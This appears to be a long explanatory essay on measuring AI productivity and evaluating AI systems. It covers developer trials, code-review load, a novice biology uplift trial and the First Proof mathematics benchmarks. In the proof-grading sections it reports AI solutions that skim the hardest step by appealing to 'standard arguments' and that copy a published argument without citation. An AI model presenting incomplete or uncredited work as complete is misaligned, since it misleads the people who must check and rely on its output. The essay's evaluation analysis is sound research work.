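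Tao's rule is about how strict a check is, and stricter checks often take longer, which raises *c* in the break-even formula. An editor can skim a long report in ten minutes or spend a day comparing every claim with its source. Skimming makes *c* small but lets mistakes through, so the real break-even rate is higher than it seems. Proof assistants are unusual because they are strict and, once someone has written the formal statement and proof, usually quick. This helps explain why people can save time by running fallible systems on thousands of mathematical problems before they can do the same with thousands of legal opinions.

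Tao also told Patel that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, and that verifying and evaluating them was now the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. When *a* is close to zero, the condition becomes *p* > *c*/*h*. If one idea in a thousand is good, a user saves time only if checking each idea takes less than a thousandth of the time needed to find a good one unaided.

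Many bad ideas fail as soon as someone tests them. OpenAI reports that Tao uses AI to try "crazier things" because a model can test an idea or run a simulation for him. Before, he could work for hours only to learn that the idea failed immediately.

### Speeding up part of a job

Even a perfect system usually speeds up only part of a job. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the job takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its former time, so the whole becomes

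1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 40% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56, times faster. Even if that 40% took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 1.67, because the other 60% would take as long as before. Any extra checking reduces the gain. In a ten-hour job, one hour of it would bring 1.56 down to 1.35.

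A literature search that once took Tao hours or weeks now takes minutes with AI, but he still does the core of his mathematics with pen and paper. He told Patel that his papers now have more graphics and code, and that without these additions they would not come together much faster than before. If he would never have drawn a diagram by hand, making it quickly with AI does not shorten the work he used to do.

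This may be one reason people report larger gains in speed than in value. In May, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a survey in which the median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

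### Programmers who thought they were faster

Some of that evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large, established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

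The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

The break-even formula suggests one way this could happen. A programmer who knows a project well can make many changes quickly, so *h* is small. If the project also has high standards, checking someone else's code may take a large part of that time. The same tool could still save time for a newcomer. The trial did not test this explanation, and 16 people are too few to represent programmers in general. The trial is much stronger evidence that users can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them.

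METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools. Its 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment, worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time per task, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

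METR itself considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks he was assigned to do without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made people more selective too.

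This could hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six tasks out of ten and 50% on the other four, and that all ten take equally long without AI. The true saving is 23%, but if programmers submit only the first six tasks, the experiment will find 5%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, compares an overall speed-up of 6% with estimates of 5% to 25% in different contexts. Some of its assumptions are deliberately generous, to show how much selection could matter.

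Recording time had also become harder. Some programmers gave a task to an AI agent and did something unrelated while it worked, so it was unclear which hours to count. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, tasks that the researchers choose, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing. Someone assigned to use no AI cannot keep individual tasks out of the experiment, but is also more likely to refuse to take part.

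### A company that tried to double its output

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying people at their ordinary jobs, although they then lose control over who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before anyone adds it to the main version.

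The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. To account for company-wide changes, they also looked at other developers at the company in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times its former level.

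Even that figure is uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and busy developers may use more AI because they are busy. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. In their data, developers gained about 12% when they started using AI and continued to improve over the following months.

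The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI raised output by about 44% in projects begun since 2022 but only by about 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. METR's first trial used mature projects, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

#### Who does the checking

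Pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

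The company kept the formula's *c* down partly by having people check less. This is a real saving only if the remaining checks are good enough. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but this measure excludes faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Attempts also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per pull request on Claude Code, the company's main AI programming tool, rose more than tenfold.

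The person who saves time by using an AI system is often not the person who checks its output. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Developers who count only their own hours may therefore see no net loss of time even when the team as a whole loses time.

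Mathematicians may face the same problem. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found that mathematics listings on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, were 33.5% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The total was 11.9% higher than expected from trends in other fields. They infer from the timing and other evidence that AI was probably involved, but they did not observe which authors used it. Whatever the cause, readers and journal referees had many more papers to check.

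### From writing code to releasing software

A pull request is only a step towards a program that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI further along the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

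With the most advanced combination of tools, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases (packaged, installable versions). The reported increase could therefore range from 30% to more than 1,600%, depending on whether someone measured releases or lines of code.

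Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, the stages where people still have to do something that AI has not made faster, such as deciding whether a program is ready. Their economic model combines the output of each stage with the human effort at the next. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, for example how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At zero, extra code is useless without more human effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25.

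To see how limiting this is, suppose that code *X* and human effort *E* have equal weight and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*E*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This is similar to the limit in Amdahl's law, where the part of the job that does not speed up eventually takes nearly all the time. The equal weights on code and human effort are only an illustration.

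Many of the extra programs also had few users. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, sharply in two. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which.

The study includes AI agents in use in 2026, so it is more current than METR's first trial. But it is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by matching developers on recent activity and checking that adopting non-AI tools did not produce a similar effect. They had little direct evidence about quality and did not cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have saved a good deal of work without producing any public release.

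### Novices in a biology laboratory

Programmers can usually run a program to see whether it works. Checking is much slower in a biology laboratory, where someone may discover a mistake only after days of work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

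The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is very weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

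The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Among participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial help.

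In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on questions they could answer at a computer. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

Beginners may also not know enough to notice a model's mistakes. The models often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Participants with a model asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have rejected the wrong answers in a minute, so a system can be worth using for an expert but not for a novice, even if it gives both the same answers.

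Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that the newest models could enable. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using AI models. The trial is still a useful warning that a high score on written questions need not carry over to physical work.

### Trials that are out of date on publication

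A randomised trial takes months to run and analyse, and AI developers may release better models before anyone reads the results. One of the programmers in METR's first trial made this objection in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a LessWrong post. He wrote that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. He had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he did not want to do them without AI, so the selection problem that affected METR's second experiment was already present in its first.

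The objection is right about the size of the effects. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence of how fast a programmer works with the tools of late 2026. In METR's second experiment, the ten programmers who returned from the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though that figure is uncertain. People also take time to learn new tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains were still growing after nine months, and a trial of a few weeks would have missed most of them.

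Even if a trial that found no benefit is outdated, the claim that the latest model doubles a programmer's speed still needs evidence. Programmers' own impressions are poor evidence, because the trials found that people judge their own speed badly. Facts about people, such as this one, may change more slowly than the models do.

An evaluator can keep an estimate current by updating only the parts that have changed. A new model changes *a* and *p*, which the evaluator can measure by running the model on the old tasks. *h* and *c* depend more on the people doing the work, so the evaluator can reuse them for a while. With GDPval's figures, a model as fast as GPT-5 that won 70% of the comparisons would make an expert about 1.7 times as fast with one attempt per task. If the model won every comparison, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast, because checking each answer would still take 109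 minutes.

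## Building a test that can register a middle level

A success rate is informative only if the test includes tasks near the limit of what a system can do. If every task is far too easy or far too hard, systems of very different ability get the same score. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems. That was just enough for a gold medal but showed little about how good the models were.

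Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why that year's International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about AI models' abilities, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. On his scale, a 5 is easy by Olympiad standards and a 50 is "brutal". An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated the five problems that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed at 50. A system that could solve problems rated up to 25 and one that could solve problems rated up to 45 would both have solved five.

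Earlier systems had already solved problems in that gap. Google's AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in the 2024 Olympiad, and in May 2025 Google announced that another of its models had solved one rated 30. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the gold-medal models produced five proofs without logical gaps even though they could submit only one answer per problem.

### Matching the questions to the system

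Exam designers handle this problem with item response theory, which in a common version uses the same S-shaped curve as ADeLe. A system with ability *a* solves a problem, or item, of difficulty *d* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − *d*))),

where *k* sets the steepness.

Statisticians measure how much a result reveals about *a* by its information, which here is *k*²*P*(1 − *P*). This is greatest when *P* is one half, which happens when the difficulty equals the ability. It falls as the outcome becomes more certain, to about a fifth of the maximum at a 95% chance of success and about a twenty-fifth at 99%.

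Suppose that Chen's ratings also describe difficulty for machines, and that *k* is 0.3. A system with ability 30 would then solve the five easier problems of 2025 and miss the hardest about 76% of the time, and a much stronger system with ability 45 would do so about 81% of the time. If the hardest problem had been rated 40 instead of 50, the weaker system would have had a 5% chance of solving it, and the stronger one 82%. For a system with ability 37.5, one problem rated 37.5 gives as much information as 11 problems rated 25 or 50.

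Difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to difficulty for machines. Chen's easiest problem needs a single geometric insight, but no publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on competition problems. Google's and OpenAI's experimental models got past the same step with paragraphs of algebra. A test designer therefore has to try candidate questions on machines, and should include several kinds of question in case one kind is unusually easy or hard for them.

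### The February pilot

First Proof, the project that ran the February 2026 challenge, uses questions harder than school contest problems and easier than famous conjectures. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose ten questions with answers of roughly five pages or less that their authors had never published, posted online or presented in a talk. Most of the questions were lemmas for longer papers. The organisers first posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them on 13 February.

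A failure on one of these questions is easier to interpret than one on an open problem, because a five-page proof shows that the question was within reach. Keeping that proof unpublished guards against contamination. If a model can recall the answers to a share *s* of the questions and would solve a share *p* of the others, it scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. With *s* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.2, a model that can solve only 20% of the questions it can't recall scores 44%.

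The pilot's results depended heavily on who entered. OpenAI's system produced about five correct proofs and Google's Aletheia about six, and together they solved as many as eight problems. The best public models had solved only two in the organisers' own tests, and groups that built harnesses around such models during the week added one more, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The companies may have had better models or harnesses, or may have used more human help than they disclosed.

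OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that Google's two agents generated solutions without human intervention, but that the team used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem. Such choices raise the apparent success rate, because a problem can count as solved even if most attempts failed.

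Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues did not call the pilot a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no formal marking scheme. The pilot helped them design a stricter test.

### How the June test removed bias

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the stricter version in *First Proof Second Batch*. They collected problems from mathematicians in ten fields, this time with proofs of up to eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. Another expert checked each human solution so that an error in the answer key would not count against a system.

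The contributors then tried the candidate problems on several leading models. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. This screening removes questions too easy to be informative. It also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematical work, so a score of 50% would not mean that a system could prove half the lemmas a mathematician needs.

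First Proof ran the entries itself, on rented computers. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to return one answer to each, with no further human contact, so people could not help or choose among answers. Only publicly available models could take part, so the results describe tools that other mathematicians could use if they could afford them. A harness could still make many attempts internally, with no limit on spending, so "one attempt" means one answer for a person to read.

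About 30 specialists graded the answers, and two or three read each one. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that a referee's opinion of a company could not affect the marks. They also gave each referee modest research funding. Volunteers tend to read the answers that interest them, but every answer in a test has to be read. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, described grading AI solutions as "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

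Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of the money as unrestricted donations, but none of it went to the organisers. First Proof published every answer, cost and referee report, so the failures are public too. According to Nature, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### Results and costs in June

Referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Because minor and major revisions were hard to tell apart, the organisers told referees to treat an error or gap as minor if they were so confident an expert could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair.

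| System | Developer | Passes out of 10 | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Princeton University | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one of the four systems, but no single system passed all seven. On two other problems, the best rating was major revisions. A simple count of passes would give those answers no credit, although the referees thought their approaches might work after substantial repair. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

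Technical faults affected two of the scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because a connection failed, and timeouts corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to its model. Momus's one pass is therefore poor evidence of what that harness can do when it runs properly.

ProofCouncil relied mainly on a model that OpenAI also entered alone. On the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil passed six and the model alone passed four, but ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much. Roughly 61% of its spending went on the three problems where it submitted a failing answer, including $951 on metric geometry, while its essentially flawless topology answer cost $44. With costs this uneven, the average cost per pass is a poor predictor of what the next problem will cost.

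The time mathematicians had spent on a problem did not predict how well the systems would do. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that he spent a third of his working time for two weeks on the metric geometry problem. Two mathematicians put four or five months of serious effort into a problem about lattices (regular grids of points, possibly in many dimensions), and two of the three systems that answered it gave essentially flawless proofs.

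The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted one problem from his recent proof about paper Möbius bands, rewording it so that a system could not just quote his results. Three systems passed by translating his argument to the new setting. Some answers reused his labels and followed his text line by line without citing him. A journal would probably have rejected a human author for this, but First Proof's rules did not let poor citation lower the grade of a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions". Because each answer received a single grade, the results did not show whether correct work was also properly credited.

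### Separate scores and penalties in October

The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and had separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank or openly incomplete one received zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and an answer passed if the referees' average was at least 0.5.

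Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can only raise a system's score, and the referee has to read the guesses. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. Submitting it raises the expected score only if *p* is above one half, so a system does better if its harness can recognise bad answers and withhold them.

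| System | Main model | Passed | Failed | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Anthropic as the developer of Siege, while academic or independent teams entered the other three harnesses. It gives the cost as $1,888 for ProofCouncil, $36 for Astra alone and about $2,000 for Humanize. That is about $210 per pass for ProofCouncil and $5 for Astra. ProofCouncil had two more passes than Astra, at an additional cost of $926 each. A mathematician who badly needs one particular lemma might pay that, but someone with a long list of lemmas would do better to try Astra on all of them first.

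Three of Siege's five answers passed, compared with four of MerLean's ten. Counting passes therefore makes Siege look slightly worse, which is misleading for anyone who has to read the answers. If every pass had scored 1 and every failure −1, Siege would have finished with 1 point and MerLean with −2. The referees' actual marks were less extreme, but a count of passes can still hide the effect of the penalty for failures.

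The other two scores, for citations and exposition, revealed weaknesses that a correctness mark would miss. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four answers, but about a third of its answers averaged a negative score. A mathematician could use most of ProofCouncil's output to find out whether a lemma is true, but would often have to rewrite the proof before putting it in a paper.

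Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run it. It scored zero, but a system could get that score whether it was slightly or far below the level of the problems. The 2025 Olympiad had the same fault in the middle of its scale. The referees' comments were more informative than the score, and judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to learn how they fail.

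First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each gained two passes between June and October. This is right for OpenAI, but the published June decisions show six passes for ProofCouncil, so it gained three. The discrepancy is probably because ProofCouncil's June total was uncertain. Scientific American had reported it as "six or seven".

### How little ten problems can settle

GPT-6 Astra's seven passes do not show that its success rate on problems of this kind is 70%. A system with a rate of 50% could be lucky, and one with a rate of 85% could be unlucky. If the underlying rate is *p*, the share of passes in *n* independent problems typically varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A common 95% interval contains every *p* that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the result:

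|0.7 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10).

Solving for *p* gives a range of about 40% to 89%, so the system might fail on most such problems or solve nearly all of them. ProofCouncil's nine passes give a range of about 60% to 98%. Humanize had no passes, but its rate could still be as high as 28%.

Comparisons are a little easier because all the systems attempted the same problems. Only problems that one system passed and the other failed help show which is better. ProofCouncil failed only once, so it must have beaten Astra on such problems by two to none or three to one. If the two systems were equally good, ProofCouncil would still do at least that well 25% or 31% of the time, respectively. The October results are weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than Astra alone. Ten problems are enough to detect a very large difference, such as the one between Astra and Humanize. Astra won that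 comparison by seven to none, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two were equally good.

These calculations account only for chance. They treat the ten problems as a random sample, but the organisers chose them for balance between fields and screened out easy ones. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the June and October results, because the problems and the scoring changed. Combining Astra's seven passes with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five would give a bigger sample, but it would mix two models and two tests.

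The score on a small test is also sensitive to the test's rules. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran their harness, Ansatz, on the June problems in September (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). They recorded eight full solutions within the time limit, a ninth when they let it run past the limit, and a tenth pass when they counted a partial result. Each change to the rules raised the score by ten percentage points. The total is not comparable with the referees' results, because an AI system assessed the proofs and the solutions had been public for three months.

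First Proof would need about 80 problems to narrow the interval around 70% to roughly ten percentage points on either side. At three referees per problem, it would need 240 specialists. Checking was already the hard part with ten problems, and Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said a main finding in June was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard FAS.

Some researchers get larger samples by giving up part of what First Proof measures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a set of 100 research-level questions, written by 49 mathematicians, that each have a unique, well-defined answer. Marking the answers takes far less work than refereeing 100 proofs, but a model can reach a correct answer by a faulty argument. Other test sets mentioned in the paper, such as LemmaBench and arXivMath, draw problems from recent papers. This provides many more questions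 and reduces the risk that the problems were in a model's training data. But the answers may be online, where a model with web access could look them up.

### Counting the steps completed

An evaluator can also learn more from each task by recording how far a system gets. This matters most in long tasks, where the overall success rate can stay near zero while a system improves considerably. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a system stops at its first failure. If it succeeds at each step with probability *q*, it finishes the whole task with probability *q*³². With *q* = 0.8 this is less than 0.1%, and with *q* = 0.9 it is about 3%. Ten attempts would probably produce no complete success in either case, but the system would complete an average of four steps with *q* = 0.8 and nearly nine with *q* = 0.9.

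The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a 32-step task in a simulated computer network. In its April 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps but never finished. Counting only complete successes would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step, even though it completed about half of the task on average.

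The rate of complete successes matters most to someone who needs the entire task done without help, while the average number of steps is more useful to someone who can take over when the system gets stuck. Mythos Preview's success rate was 30%, but with only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Completing 22 of 32 steps isn't necessarily completing 69% of the work, because the last ten steps may be much harder.

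Proofs make this difficulty particularly clear. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues found that AI solutions often gave the routine parts in great detail but skimmed over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A grader who gave one mark per correct line could award such a solution 90% even if it lacked the idea the proof depends on.

*PACE* (2026), a paper on a system for proving research results, reduces this problem by dividing each of 51 proofs into weighted claims. It reports one total that gives partial credit for incomplete arguments and another that counts only claims the system has fully proved. A system that gets halfway on every claim scores 50% on the first total and 0% on the second. Partial credit alone would not distinguish it from a system that fully proves claims worth half the total weight and makes no progress on the rest.

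### How quickly a test wears out

A test that suits today's systems may be saturated within a year. miniF2F, a set of 244 contest problems for systems that write formal proofs, lasted longer. *From Solvers to Research* reports a best result of 29.2% in September 2021 and 99.6%, or all but one problem, in July 2025. The later system was allowed much more computation, so some of the gain came from more searching.

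FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was saturated within fourteen months. The best score was about 5% when the set was released in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

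The two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different tests. The original tier had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%, and an evaluator may mistake the faulty questions for very hard ones.

Contamination can also speed up saturation. In their February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues noted that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to some of its problems and solutions. This does not show that OpenAI trained Astra on them, and Astra's strong result on First Proof's unpublished problems makes it unlikely that access explains most of the rise. But an evaluator can rule out contamination more easily by using questions that no developer has seen.

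Item response theory gives a rough estimate of how long a test remains useful. In the formula above, the log odds of success, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), equal *k*(*a* − *d*), so they grow steadily if ability does. On FrontierMath Tier 4, they rose from about −2.9 to 3.7 in fourteen months, or by nearly 0.5 a month. At that rate, a score takes about six months to climb from 20% to 80%, the range in which a test separates the best systems well. To keep the best systems in that range, an evaluator would need new questions about twice a year.

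First Proof has moved faster than that, with new problems in February, June and October and another set due in January. It has to replace the problems anyway, because they can't safely be reused once they and their solutions are published. The limit on the length of the human proofs has also risen from about five pages to eight and then 12, which probably makes the problems harder as the systems improve.

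A designer could instead make the test last longer by including a wide range of difficulty from the start. At any time, though, most questions would be too easy or too hard to be informative, and specialists would still have to mark all the answers. Frequent small tests make better use of the referees' time, but their scores are hard to compare. Astra had seven passes in October and its predecessor had five in June, but this difference may understate the progress between them if the October problems were harder. Running an older model on each new set would show how much the difficulty had changed. First Proof could do this in January by giving the new problems to GPT-6 Astra as well as its successors.

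## Testing systems that check other work

In June, First Proof needed about 30 specialists to grade four systems' answers to ten problems. An AI system that could do part of this work would make much larger tests possible. Journals could use such a system too. Nee and colleagues counted the author names that appeared on at least ten new arXiv mathematics papers in the first eight months of each year, and found 170% more in 2026 than in 2025. But AI checkers also make mistakes, and their users need to know how often and what kind.

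### What counts as a correct verdict

Verification can mean several tasks, and each needs a different answer key. When a system judges a whole proof, the evaluator compares its verdict with a specialist's. Checking only the final answer can be much more lenient than checking the proof. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that OpenAI's o3 model scored almost 30% lower on one set of competition problems when it needed a valid proof as well as a correct answer.

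If the task is to find the first wrong step in a proof, a specialist has to mark every step in advance. A checker then gets no credit for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason. For published papers, the answer key usually consists of errors that the authors later admitted. A complaint that matches none of them may be a false alarm or a real error that nobody has reported.

In code review, the checker decides whether a proposed change to a program does what it should without breaking anything else. Automated tests supply part of the answer key, but a change can pass every test and still be wrong. Changes that developers later reverse reveal some of the faults that the tests miss.

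Specialists make mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 AI-written proofs and had 13 judges, all former Olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection contests, mark each one correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

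(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of about 5%. The true rate is probably higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and two judges who overlook the same subtle error will agree.

Graders agree less often on harder mathematics with a finer scale. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level problems, graders scored each answer's progress from 0 to 3. In 144 comparisons of two graders' scores, the scores matched 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. An AI grader that matched a specialist's score on only 60% of such answers might therefore be about as consistent as a second specialist.

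### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 proofs are correct. A checker that accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate) would accept 90 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it accepts would be wrong.

A checker with 90% accuracy, meaning that 90% of its verdicts are right, may be no more accurate than one that rejects everything unread. If 900 of 1,000 proofs are wrong, rejecting them all also gives 90% accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models as judges on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

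In general, if a share π of the proofs is correct, and the checker accepts correct proofs at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, then the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Cutting *f* from 10% to 1% in the example leaves nine wrong proofs among the 99 accepted, so about 91% of accepted proofs are correct. A better source of proofs would also help. If half of the 1,000 proofs were correct, 90% of those the original checker accepted would be correct.

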